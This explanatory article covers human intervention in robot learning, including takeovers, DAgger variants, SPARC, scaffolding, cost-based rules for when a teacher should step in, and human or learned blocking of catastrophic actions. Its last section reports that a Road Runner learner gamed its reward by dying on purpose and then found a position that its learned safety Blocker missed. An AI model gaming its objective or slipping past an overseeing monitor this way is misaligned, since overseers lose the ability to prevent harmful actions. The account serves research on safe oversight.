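# Human intervention in robot learning: when a teacher should stop or redirect the robot, and how to measure constructive interventions

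## What does it mean to intervene in a robot's learning?

Human intervention in robot learning means that a robot attempts a task by itself while a person watches, ready to stop it, take control or redirect it. Engineers use these interventions as training data so that the robot needs less help on later attempts. The method belongs to a wider field that Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025) set out to define in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, after three workshops of researchers in human-robot interaction. Their definition has four conditions: at least one robot interacts with at least one person, the robot gets better at a task because of the interaction, the person influences what the robot does, and the robot influences what the person does in return. A robot that guesses people's moods with a ready-made classifier does not qualify, even though it contains a learning algorithm, but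 it would if people's reactions trained the classifier while they talked to the robot.

### The basic vocabulary

Suppose a robot arm is learning to take cups from a table and stand them on a shelf. Many times a second, its computer receives a camera image and the arm's joint positions (together, the *state*) and tells the motors to make a small movement (the *action*). The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*, which is now usually a neural network. Training the arm means changing this rule.

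A first policy can come from *demonstrations*. A person carries out the task with the arm, and the computer records the state and the action at every step. The person may guide the arm by hand or steer it with a device such as a joystick or a virtual-reality controller (*teleoperation*). *Behavioural cloning* then trains the network to make the teacher's actions the most probable ones in the recorded states. The arm does not practise during this training. When it later runs alone, small errors carry it into positions that the teacher never showed, where it makes further errors.

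In *reinforcement learning*, the arm learns by trying movements, receiving a number called the reward after each, and changing its policy to collect more reward. Suppose the reward is 1 at the moment a cup stands safely on the shelf and 0 at every other moment. The goal is then to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward t steps from now and γ, the discount factor, is a number a little below 1 that makes later success worth less.

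The *Q-value* of an action is this expected total if the arm takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards. Suppose the gripper is holding a cup just above the shelf and γ is 0.99. If lowering the cup gently succeeds nine times in ten and the reward arrives ten steps later, the Q-value of lowering is 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.81. Letting go at once might succeed two times in ten, which gives a Q-value of about 0.2. An onlooker who grabs the arm just as the gripper starts to open has in effect roughly estimated that difference.

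### The intervention loop

Training with interventions runs in a cycle.

1. The robot acts. The current policy moves the arm towards a cup.
2. The person watches and compares the movement with what a good attempt would look like.
3. The person steps in. The gripper has closed on the rim, the cup is tilting, and the person presses a button and steers the arm with a joystick.
4. Control returns. Once the cup hangs upright the person lets go of the button, and the policy carries on from there, without going back to the start.
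5. The computer stores the data. Some systems keep only the stretch that the person steered. Others also keep the robot's own movements, with a mark for who was in control.
6. Training updates the policy, either after a batch of attempts or while the arm is still moving, in which case the teacher sees the effect of a correction straight away and can correct again.

The cycle repeats with the new policy until the teacher finds the behaviour good enough or sees no further improvement. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods that keep a teacher involved while the robot learns, represents the teacher's contribution at each time step t as a pair of values. hₜ is the content of the feedback, and gₜ is 1 if the teacher gave feedback at that step and 0 if not. If the teacher steers the arm with a joystick for three seconds, at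 ten time steps a second, then g is 1 for those thirty steps and 0 for the rest of the attempt, and h holds thirty joystick commands.

The notation is useful because it separates what a teacher conveys from when the teacher conveys it. Celemin and colleagues let both depend on everything the robot has done so far in the attempt, since a person may react to a clumsy approach that began some seconds earlier. Their equations also make the large simplifying assumption that the teacher responds in the same way throughout training, though they acknowledge that a teacher's understanding of the task can change. Baraka and colleagues object that current algorithms often treat teachers as fixed and reliable, although real teachers get tired, get frustrated and change their strategies.

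### Kinds of intervention

A person can step in by several routes, and each leaves a different trace in the data.

| Intervention | In the cup task | What the data then hold |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | The person hits the stop button as the cup tilts | A sign that the last movements were unacceptable, with no better action |
| Taking over | The person steers the arm, rights the cup and hands control back | The teacher's action in every state along the way |
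| Pushing the arm | The person presses the forearm a few centimetres away from the shelf edge while the policy keeps running | The direction and size of a change to the intended path |
| Moving the object | The person turns the cup so that its handle faces the gripper | A new and easier situation, with no action to copy |
| Vetoing | A screen shows the planned grasp and the person refuses it | One rejected action, before it had any effect |

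Takeovers and pushes are *corrections*, which redirect the arm towards better behaviour, whereas a stop or veto alone only rules something out. A takeover is what Celemin and colleagues call an absolute correction. It shows the arm what to do, so the teacher must be able to do the task. A push is a relative correction, for which the teacher needs only a sense of the right direction, and many small pushes can add up to the right movement. In some experiments with relative corrections, given as simple signals for "more" or "less", robots ended up better at the task than their teachers.

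A robot can learn different things from the same kind of intervention. One research group used touch sensors on a humanoid robot to detect how far a person had displaced its hand, and added the displaced positions to the training set as points to copy. Other groups have assumed that the teacher prefers the path after a push to the path the robot had planned, and have used the comparison to infer what the teacher wants in general. So from a single push, the cup arm might learn a new route to this shelf, or it might learn to keep clear of edges. Engineers can also use takeovers in different ways. In one navigation project, which Celemin and colleagues also describe, people took control whenever a mobile robot was failing. The engineers trained a model to predict when a person would next have to take over, rather than training the robot to copy the person's steering, and the robot planned its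 route to avoid such places.

### Rewards, advice and demonstrations in advance

People can teach a robot without intervening. Baraka and colleagues find four main teaching signals in the literature: demonstration, correction, evaluation and ranking. In evaluation, the teacher presses a button for "good" or "bad" while the robot arm keeps following its policy. Celemin and colleagues trace this scheme back to the clicker training of dogs. Evaluations are easy to give, but they don't show the robot what to do instead, so an arm that gets a "bad" for gripping an object by the rim still has to discover the handle. A mistaken "bad" also takes many later signals to undo, whereas a teacher who steers the arm wrongly can see the effect and add good examples until they outnumber the bad one. In ranking, the teacher compares whole attempts, and the algorithm has to work out which movement made one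 attempt better than another.

*Advice* is harder to separate from intervention. A person intervenes when their act, spoken or otherwise, changes the movement under way. Saying "stop" is therefore an intervention if it cuts the motors. A remark such as "a little slower near the shelf" is advice, because the arm keeps moving as before until software turns the words into a change of policy. The remark does aim to fix a fault, and Baraka and colleagues count spoken instructions among corrections.

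A demonstration recorded before training is the closest thing to a takeover, because a person steers the robot in both. They differ in how the arm reaches the states where the person steers. In a demonstration, the teacher's own movements produce those states, and a competent teacher seldom lets a cup slip from the grip. A takeover starts in whatever state the robot's policy has produced, which may be one where the cup is already slipping.

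### Requested and teacher-initiated interventions

An intervention is *teacher-initiated* if the person steps in unasked, and *requested* if the robot or an experimenter asks for help. For example, the robot's arm may stop with a cup in mid-air and a lamp light up, or the experimenter may tell the participant to take over. Baraka and colleagues similarly classify whole systems as human-driven, robot-driven or hybrid. For takeovers, Celemin and colleagues use the terms *human-gated*, where the person decides when control changes hands, and *robot-gated*, where the robot's software determines this, usually from an estimate of its own uncertainty or of the risk ahead.

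An unprompted takeover is evidence that the person thought the robot arm needed help. When the software lights a lamp to prompt the takeover, it mostly reflects the software's threshold for lighting the lamp and the person's willingness to comply. A combined count of prompted and unprompted takeovers is therefore a poor measure of either kind.

### Where the idea comes from

In power stations and aircraft cockpits, a person often watches an automated system and only occasionally steps in. Engineers call this *supervisory control*. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes it as a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the experience. It defines intervening as breaking into the automatic control loop to switch tasks, handle an emergency by hand or make repairs. Its simplest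 example is an elevator operator who notices a passenger about to enter and presses the button that reverses the closing doors. Sheridan's later list, in *Automation*, makes diagnosing problems before intervening a separate function. This fits robot teaching well, because a person has to notice that a grasp is going wrong before deciding whether to do anything about it.

In both lists, only the human supervisor learns. The elevator doors will close on the next passenger exactly as they did on the last one. A learning robot also changes, so an intervention can teach the arm something useful or something bad, whether or not it saves the cup. Researchers therefore need a notion of a *constructive* intervention, one that leaves the task or the robot's later skill better off than if the teacher had not intervened.

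The techniques came from *learning from demonstration*, the branch of robotics that derives policies from human examples. At first, people recorded all the examples before training began. According to Celemin and colleagues, Chernova and Veloso changed this in 2009 with a robot that stopped and requested a demonstration when its confidence was low, and whose teacher could also correct any mistake it made. Ross and colleagues' 2011 method, DAgger, required the teacher to supply the right action for every state the robot visited, which is barely feasible for a human when the robot acts many times a second. In 2019, Kelly and colleagues' HG-DAgger let the person decide when to take control.

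The idea of *scaffolding* comes from developmental psychology. Applying it to robots has some basis, since Baraka and colleagues cite studies in which people taught robots much as they teach children. David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term in 1976, after observing a tutor who helped children with a construction puzzle. They meant help that lets a learner achieve something "which would be beyond his unassisted efforts" (quoted in Hendrick, *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*). Rogoff's *Apprenticeship in Thinking* (1990) lists what such a tutor does: win the child's interest, simplify the task, keep the child working towards the goal, point out where the result falls short of the ideal, control frustration, and demonstrate.

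*The Why?* (Wood, 2021), the text of a 2002 keynote address, arranges help on five levels. For the cups, these would be, from least to most help, a general remark ("I'm not sure about that"), a specific one ("turn it upright"), a specific one with pointing, a choice between two next steps, and doing the action for the learner. The tutor moves up a level when the learner fails and down when the learner succeeds. A takeover starts at the top level. Moving the cup resembles what mothers did in Wood's studies when they rested a hand over a block so that the child could attend to the others.

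The evidence for the up-and-down rule is weaker than its fame suggests. It rested on an experiment published in 1978 by Wood and two colleagues, who divided 32 children among four teaching methods. Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds, randomly assigned to demonstration, verbal instruction, a mixture of the two, or help that followed the rule. The rule gave no advantage when the children later worked alone. Tutors followed their instructions about as well as in the original (68.9% against 70%), so careless tutoring probably doesn't explain the result. Smit said in Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research* that scaffolding may still work, but that it depends on timing and dosing in ways the simple rule misses. The replication covered only one puzzle and one age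 group, so it can't settle how to teach a robot, but it does mean that roboticists who adopt the vocabulary of scaffolding still lack a proven rule for when to help.

Wood had once thought it fairly straightforward to say if and when a tutor should intervene, but by 2002 he held that there is no general answer to how long a learner should struggle first. The tutoring software he built with Heather Wood gave help only when the child asked. He also called holding back a fundamental and very stressful problem in teaching. In his example, a six-year-old girl was showing a boy how to count on from a ten-pence coin. She gave him the coin, started the count and then stepped back, which let him show whether he could carry on.

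## Why does the robot need some autonomy before a teacher can step in?

A teacher has something to stop or redirect only when the robot chooses at least some of its own movements. When someone steers a robot arm with a joystick, that person chooses every movement, so if the gripper closes on the rim of a cup, the mistake is theirs.

Recorded demonstrations can be used to train the arm's policy, but they don't show the policy's faults, because they contain only situations that the teacher's movements led to. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed this with two video games. In a racing game, karts could fall off a track floating in space. A policy that copied a human driver did no better with more laps to copy, because nearly all the laps were alike and included few recoveries from mistakes. In Super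 Mario Bros., the demonstrator (a planning program) always jumped well before an obstacle. The policy that copied it often got Mario stuck right up against an obstacle, because no example covered that position.

These faults became visible when the policies played on their own. A teacher therefore has to let a robot act to find out where it needs help. The robot needs only enough autonomy to choose its next movement, and the teacher can still overrule it.

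### How small errors add up

We can calculate a worst case for a policy that only copies the teacher. Suppose a task takes T steps, and each step has a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Suppose the policy's action differs from the teacher's in a fraction ε of the states in the teacher's demonstrations. If ε₁ is the chance that they differ at step 1, ε₂ the chance at step 2, and so on, these chances add up to Tε.

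Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the teacher would have done, so the robot is still in familiar states. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ. After it, the robot may be somewhere that no demonstration covered, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. There are at most T of those steps, so

extra cost ≤ ε₁T + ε₂T + … = T × Tε = T²ε.

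With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the limit is 100² × 0.001 = 10. Roughly one attempt in ten contains a mistake, and in the worst case that mistake ruins the whole attempt. Doubling the task's length quadruples the limit.

The limit is lower for a policy that seldom errs in the states its own actions lead to. Ross and colleagues prove this by imagining that the robot and the teacher share an attempt. Compare an attempt in which the robot acts for t steps and the teacher finishes with one in which the robot acts for t − 1 steps and the teacher finishes. The two differ in a single action. If the robot and the teacher would choose the same action at step t, nothing changes. If they would not, the difference is the cost of one mistake that the teacher then cleans up. Call the largest such cost u. Each extra step under the robot's control then adds at most uεₜ, where εₜ is now the chance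 of a disagreement in the robot's own states. Going from an attempt wholly by the teacher to one wholly by the robot takes T of these changes, so

extra cost ≤ uε₁ + uε₂ + … = uTε.

With the same numbers, the limit is now 0.1u. If a teacher can right a tilting cup by wasting three steps, u is 3 and the limit is 0.3 instead of 10. If the cup has shattered, u may be close to 100, and the limit is then close to 10 again. Formally, u is the largest gap between the Q-value of the teacher's action and that of any other action, assuming that the teacher acts from then on. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) call u the recoverability parameter in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*.

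### DAgger and what its guarantee leaves out

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is a procedure for lowering the error rate in the robot's own states.

1. The teacher demonstrates the task, and a first policy learns to copy the demonstrations.
2. The policy runs, and the computer records every state it reaches.
3. The teacher gives the right action for each of those states, whatever the robot did there.
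4. The computer adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy.
5. After many rounds of steps 2 to 4, the engineers keep the policy that performs best in a test.

In an optional version, a weighted coin toss at each step decides whether the robot carries out the teacher's action or the policy's. The teacher's share, β, is larger in early rounds and then shrinks, so that a poor early policy doesn't fill the data with useless states. In the racing game, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds of one lap each, and never after fifteen.

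Both formulas only set upper limits on how badly the robot can do. They also use different error rates. Cloning's ε is measured on the states the teacher visits and DAgger's on the states the robot visits, which may be harder to learn because they include the aftermath of mistakes. DAgger's guarantee also holds only if some available policy does well on all the collected states, and if the learning algorithm has "no regret", meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues derive this property from strong convexity, a mathematical condition that deep neural networks don't meet. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that the bounds don't guarantee performance with a finite amount of data. The original paper does have a version for finite data, but its basic form needs on the order of u²T² rounds. For 100 steps and u = 1, that is about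 10,000 rounds, far more than a human teacher would sit through.

A policy can also be bad despite a low average error. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, imagine a racing car at a fork between a paved road and a muddy track. An early policy takes the muddy track. The teacher marks that choice as wrong but agrees with nearly everything the car does afterwards to drive well in the mud. The policy therefore has a low average error on the states it visits, but it still loses the race. Laskey and colleagues proved that in some environments DAgger can converge to an inferior policy even with unlimited data, while learning from plain demonstrations leads to the best one.

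Theorists have since asked whether the robot needs to act during training at all. Foster and colleagues showed that part of the T² penalty for cloning comes from how engineers score errors. They studied the logarithmic loss, which is higher when the policy gave less probability to the teacher's action. With this loss, the penalty need only grow in proportion to T, provided that one network handles all time steps, the teacher always acts the same way in the same state, and the network can represent the teacher's policy. No interactive method can improve on that without further assumptions.

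These results apply better to moves in a board game than to movements of an arm, which vary continuously and so can never be copied exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that with continuous actions, the errors of a simple cloned policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the physical system settles by itself after a disturbance. They also found remedies that need no teacher on hand. The policy can commit to short sequences of actions (*action chunking*) or generate its actions with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a movement. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking and wider-ranging demonstrations for the same problem.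 Many current robots already use chunking or diffusion, so the classic formula may overstate their errors.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, proved that a learner that can query the expert during practice needs to represent only the expert's Q-values, which can be far simpler than the expert's full policy. Learning from recordings alone can't exploit this in general. In their simulated control tasks, interaction helped most when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. Laskey and colleagues saw a similar pattern ten years earlier in 100 random grid worlds, where DAgger beat plain demonstrations for a simple linear policy but lost its lead when the policy was a deep decision tree.

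How much a robot learns from acting during training depends on its network, its demonstrations and its task. The teacher's need to watch it act depends less on these factors, because even a policy that needs no corrections has to run before anyone can tell that it needs none.

### From labelling actions to taking the wheel

Laskey and colleagues found that people are poorly suited to DAgger's labelling. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then taught in two ways, with the order balanced across students. In one, they gave 40 more demonstrations. In the other, they watched 40 of the robot's attempts on half-speed video and labelled them with a mouse. Policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for those trained with the DAgger-style labels.

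The labels were part of the problem, because people are poor at reporting what command they would have given when they can't see its effect. Five of the students later drove the robot and then tried to reproduce their own commands in the labelling program. The correlation between their driving commands and their labels was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for forward and backward movement.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) describes a related problem when a coin toss decides whether the person or the policy has control. The car responds to the driver's steering only some of the time, which feels like a delay. Drivers then overcorrect or change their habits, and the policy learns the distorted behaviour. In the paper's method, human-gated DAgger, the policy drives until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe state. The person then takes over completely, steers back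 to safety and returns control. The computer stores the person's actions only during these takeovers.

Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on weaving between parked cars on a two-lane road, first in simulation and then in a real car with virtual obstacles. All three policies started from 10,000 of the driver's actions and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily, while DAgger became erratic in later rounds, when the policy had more control. On five test layouts with the real car, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger did neither. DAgger and HG-DAgger differed by only two events, so chance could explain the difference. HG-DAgger's steering was also 21% closer to a human driver's than DAgger's was.

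The takeovers also showed where the policy was weak. The policy consisted of several networks, and the researchers measured how much these networks disagreed when the driver stepped in. They used the average disagreement from the later takeovers as a warning level. In simulation, the car collided 12 times as often per metre when it started in states above that level as when it started in states below it.

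Engineers still use the scheme from those older driving experiments. *DeMaVLA* (2026) uses human-gated takeover on a clothes-folding robot and also stores only the stretches that the person controls. Robot-gated variants of the scheme exist too. In *RoboPrompt* (2026), people gave sparse guidance to a robot that inserted bread, hung up cups and pushed a ball. Over successive DAgger rounds, the robot succeeded more often and needed less steering or about the same amount.

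Recent work shows that a teacher can correct a robot's policy without the robot moving. *HIL-UMI* (2026) points out that corrections on physical robots tie up hardware and operators, and uses handheld grippers instead. *SteerUMI* (2026) looks for weaknesses in the current policy and collects corrective demonstrations with handheld devices, without running a robot. The teacher still responds to a particular policy's faults, so the policy has to make choices even if no robot carries them out.

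### What makes autonomy interruptible

A robot can act alone in a way that leaves the teacher no chance to help, so its autonomy has to meet several practical conditions before a teacher can intervene.

The teacher must be able to see what the robot is about to do. Action chunking makes this harder, because the arm may have carried out part of a bad sequence before its consequences show. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the operator a headset that shows the gripper's predicted path in the real workspace. The preview covers the next 30 actions, or 1.5 seconds, and refreshes every half second. If the path looks wrong, the operator takes over before the arm follows it.

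They compared this system with HG-DAgger on real tasks such as folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer, with five correction episodes per condition. Average success rose from 44.0% to 70.3% for a diffusion policy, and from 57.8% to 76.9% for X-VLA, a large pretrained model that turns images and instructions into movements. The system also has its own training method, which teaches the policy to prefer the operator's movement to the one it had planned, so the gain can't be attributed to the preview alone. Policies that learned from early corrections also made about a tenth as many needless recovery movements in successful attempts.

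Seeing the robot's plan doesn't help a teacher who has no time to react. *From Evaluating to Teaching*, by Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, gives the example of a partly autonomous car that detects an obstacle. The car can't wait for approval before making an emergency stop, but a needless emergency stop is also dangerous. A person can't practically approve such split-second decisions in advance.

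A teacher must be able to stop the robot immediately, without having to think about how. In Kelly and colleagues' car, the expert took over by turning the steering wheel, and a separate safety driver sat ready throughout. Jiang and colleagues' operators intervene by squeezing a trigger on a hand controller.

The robot's mistakes should also be recoverable, which is what a small u means. Mistakes with objects are often easier to fix than mistakes with people. A gripper can pick up a dropped towel, but someone who has lost trust in a robot may not give it another chance.

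Finally, control must pass smoothly between robot and teacher. In Kelly and colleagues' study, a driver who took over had sole control of the car until they pressed a button to hand it back. In Jiang and colleagues' system, the headset keeps showing the policy's new predictions during a takeover, so the operator can wait for a good plan before handing back control. When a takeover starts, the software also matches the hand controller's position to the gripper's so that the arm doesn't jump.

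### The case for full control

Senft and colleagues argue that most benefits of having a person in the learning loop appear only when that person has complete control of the robot's behaviour, and that scoring its actions afterwards is not enough. Control makes early learning safe, because the teacher can block a bad action before it does harm. It also speeds up learning by keeping the robot in relevant situations, lets teachers fit the behaviour to their own needs, and gives them grounds for trusting the robot later. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that this control requires a more complicated interface, puts the teacher under time pressure, and lets the teacher's errors pass into the policy.

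Under their definition of control, the teacher must be able to ensure that the robot does what the teacher wants, but needn't choose every action. Their method, SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies), works like predictive text on a phone. At first the teacher selects every action. The robot learns from these choices and begins to propose actions. The teacher can confirm a proposal, cancel it or choose something else. If the teacher does nothing, the robot carries out its proposal after a short delay.

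Senft, Baxter and colleagues (*Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*) had 40 people, mostly new to machine learning, teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. With one method, SPARC, the robot looked at the object it was about to use and waited two seconds for a correction. With the other, people rewarded or punished actions afterwards and could draw the robot's attention to objects. Everyone used both methods, with the order balanced across participants. With SPARC, they taught more of the recipe in less time, caused fewer failures (such as putting a spoon in the oven) and reported a lower workload. In the last SPARC session, the median participant taught the whole recipe without a failure.

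Of the 40 participants, 38 preferred SPARC, and half of the 40 mentioned control or commands when explaining their choice. But ten found the other method more natural, some because the robot seemed to think for itself. The kitchen was a favourable test for SPARC because the same action always had the same result, and a robot could succeed largely by repeating the teacher's commands.

### A robot tutor in two primary schools

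A classroom is less predictable. In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues used SPARC in two schools in Plymouth, England, where children aged 8 to 10 played a touchscreen game about food chains. A small humanoid robot, a NAO, could move animals towards their food, give hints or offer encouragement. It had 655 possible actions and represented the situation with 210 numbers.

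The study compared three groups of 25 children. One group played with a passive robot that gave only initial instructions. In the supervised group, a psychology PhD student taught the robot from a tablet while the children played. She didn't know the hypotheses, though she later became a co-author. The third group then played with the robot acting alone, using what she had taught it in a little over three hours.

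The autonomous robot used only kinds of action that the teacher had used, with similar timing, though it used some more often than she did and others less often. Children with the supervised or autonomous robot discovered more correct links between animals and food during the game than children with the passive robot, and these two groups did about equally well. Gains on the knowledge tests did not differ meaningfully between the three groups. On average, children with the passive robot learned 12% of what they had not known at the start, compared with 11% with the supervised robot and 14% with the autonomous one.

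The study therefore shows that a robot can pick up a teacher's habits under full supervision and then reproduce their effect on play. It doesn't show that those habits were good teaching, or that a simple hand-written program would have done worse. *LEADOR* (Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan, 2021), a guide to designing robots with teachers, therapists and other experts, describes a later project in which a fitness instructor taught a robot coach in a similar way. It reports that comparing this approach with rules designed by an expert showed the value of live teaching.

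With SPARC, the teacher was expected to accept more proposals and choose fewer actions herself as the robot learned, but all the counts stayed roughly level across the 25 children. Her diary helps explain why. In the first sessions she cancelled suggestions wholesale to be safe, and the robot made so many that she had little time to judge them. She later reported that the work had become easier and that many suggestions were good, but also wrote that "I still tend not to let it carry out its suggested actions". A cancelled proposal therefore did not necessarily mean that the proposal was bad. Because there was only one teacher, we cannot tell how much of this was personal habit.

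### Robot initiative under human control

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the robot can take the initiative while the teacher keeps final authority. This excludes only the extremes, where the teacher steers by joystick the whole time or nobody can stop the arm. In SPARC, the robot can suggest an action at every step and the teacher can refuse it. HG-DAgger gives the robot more autonomy because its actions take effect immediately, but the teacher can still take control.

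Because errors compound, a robot needs practice recovering from them, which it doesn't get if the teacher blocks every mistake in advance. The robot never reaches the states those mistakes would have led to, and its data come to resemble ordinary demonstrations. It can learn from rejected proposals what to avoid, but not how to recover. This probably mattered little in the food-chain game, where an ill-timed word of encouragement hardly changes what happens next. But a kart whose driver always catches it early would have few chances to learn how to come back from the edge. Jiang and colleagues, whose system is designed to prevent errors, also accept that recovery movements are valuable when a robot has to retry a task.

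## When should a teacher step in, and when should the robot be left to err?

A teacher who sees a cup tilting in a robot's gripper can either step in or risk a broken cup. Stepping in takes effort and prevents anyone from learning how the robot's own attempt would have ended. The best choice can be calculated in simple cases, though people may not act on it in practice.

### A simple decision rule

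The following rule is a deliberate simplification and doesn't come from a published study. A teacher should step in when

(p − q)L > c + V.

Here p is the chance that the attempt fails if the teacher holds back, and q is the chance that it fails despite the teacher's help. L is the loss from a failure, and c is the loss from intervening, such as effort and time. V is the value of what the robot would learn from the outcome of its own attempt, beyond what the correction would teach it. The left side is the average loss that help prevents, and the right side is the total loss from helping.

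Suppose the tilting cup will fall with probability 0.4, and a broken cup adds 10 minutes of work. A takeover takes 1 minute and lowers the chance of failure to 0.05. The robot would learn nothing extra from the outcome, so V is 0. The teacher should step in, because 1 minute of help prevents an average loss of 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 minutes. The total work averages 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 minutes if the teacher steps in and 0.4 × 10 = 4 minutes if not.

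A robot usually still has some chance of failing when a teacher helps, because teachers make mistakes too. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found that when eight people supervised a simulated robot, their corrections were often much worse than the best available action.

V is the hardest quantity to estimate, and it can decide whether the teacher should step in. In the example, the teacher should hold back if V is above 2.5. Each failure counts as a loss of 10, so this requires only just over a one-in-four chance that finishing the attempt would prevent one later failure that the correction would not. V can also be negative, if the correction teaches the robot more than the outcome would.

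*DICE* (2026) defines a similar quantity for software tutors. The "Intervention Value" of a tutor's action is the student's expected progress after that action minus the expected progress without intervention. A negative value means the help makes things worse. To estimate it, the researchers generate several continuations with a simulated student and have a language model judge each one. Roboticists with a good simulator could similarly estimate p and q by running an attempt many times from the same state, with and without help.

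### The value of waiting

Under the rule, a teacher steps in immediately or not at all, but a teacher can often wait a second to see what happens. In the example, six in ten tilting cups would have been fine without help. If waiting reveals which cups will fall, the teacher can take over only when the robot needs it, but late help is less reliable.

| Choice | Average cost in minutes |
|---|---|
| Never step in | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
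| Step in now | 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 |
| Wait, if late help fails 20% of the time | 0.4 × (1 + 0.2 × 10) = 1.2 |
| Wait, if late help fails 50% of the time | 0.4 × (1 + 0.5 × 10) = 2.4 |

Waiting is the best choice as long as late help fails less than 27.5% of the time. It therefore suits slow tasks with mistakes that are easy to undo, such as folding a towel, much better than handling a full glass. A preview of the robot's plan, like the one in Jiang and colleagues' headset, gives the teacher some of the information they would get by waiting, but before the arm moves.

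Waiting can also show why the robot is failing. In *Task Instruction*, Shah, Gluck and colleagues imagine a person teaching a humanoid robot to clean a window. The robot tries to pick up a cloth and fails twice, then the teacher offers it a sponge. One failed grasp could be bad luck, but a second makes it more likely that the gripper can't hold a cloth at all, in which case more attempts would teach the robot nothing about cleaning windows. A failed grasp does almost no harm here, so the teacher can let the robot try a second time before stepping in.

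### When to stop and when to redirect

Stopping the robot prevents harm but doesn't get the task done. Suppose the arm is moving towards a glass at the edge of the shelf, and breaking the glass would waste 10 minutes. Stopping the arm is sure to save the glass, but it ends the attempt, and resetting takes 3 minutes. Steering around the glass takes 1 minute, but the teacher may hit it. Steering loses less time on average if the chance of hitting the glass is below 20%, because 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3. A practised operator should therefore redirect the arm, while a beginner, or anyone with only a split second to react, should stop it.

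Stopping works only if the robot can safely stand still. A cup already slipping from the gripper will fall even if the motors stop. When standing still is safe, the teacher can stop the arm and take time to think before steering it.

A redirection must also fix what went wrong. In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm closed its gripper without catching the ring it was supposed to move. An automatic recovery system called AutoSERL steered the arm back to the demonstrated path but didn't reopen the gripper, so the arm went through the rest of the task without the ring. The paper's own system reopened the gripper, realigned it and grasped the ring on the second try.

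### Blocking every catastrophe

For some failures, L is so large that nothing the robot could learn would justify letting them happen. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) call an action catastrophic if the human overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For a car, hitting a pedestrian is catastrophic, while driving slowly is only poor performance. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't rule out catastrophic actions, because the learner learns that an action is bad by trying it or something like it.

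Researchers tested human blocking on three Atari video games. Losing at Atari does no real harm, so they chose certain events to treat as catastrophes. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen; in Space Invaders, shooting the player's own defensive barriers; and in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level. A person watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the program chose a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the program received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over supervision for another 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

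Without oversight, the programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, blocking cut the death rate fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. Programs that received penalties without blocking never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the learner kept partly forgetting to avoid catastrophic actions. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten.

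Road Runner was harder because the program could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level than by playing the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the program found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote, in a position that the Blocker did not classify as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the 20,000 training labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

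All these catastrophes were what Saunders and colleagues call "locally avoidable", meaning that changing course at the last moment prevents them. In the decision rule, q stays close to zero until just before the catastrophe, so the overseer loses nothing by waiting. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about dangers that a teacher must foresee well in advance.

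The greatest obstacle was labour. The time a person must spend watching is the time per observation, times the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, times the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong, that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. But once the program had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where a learner might need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, the researchers estimated at least a year.

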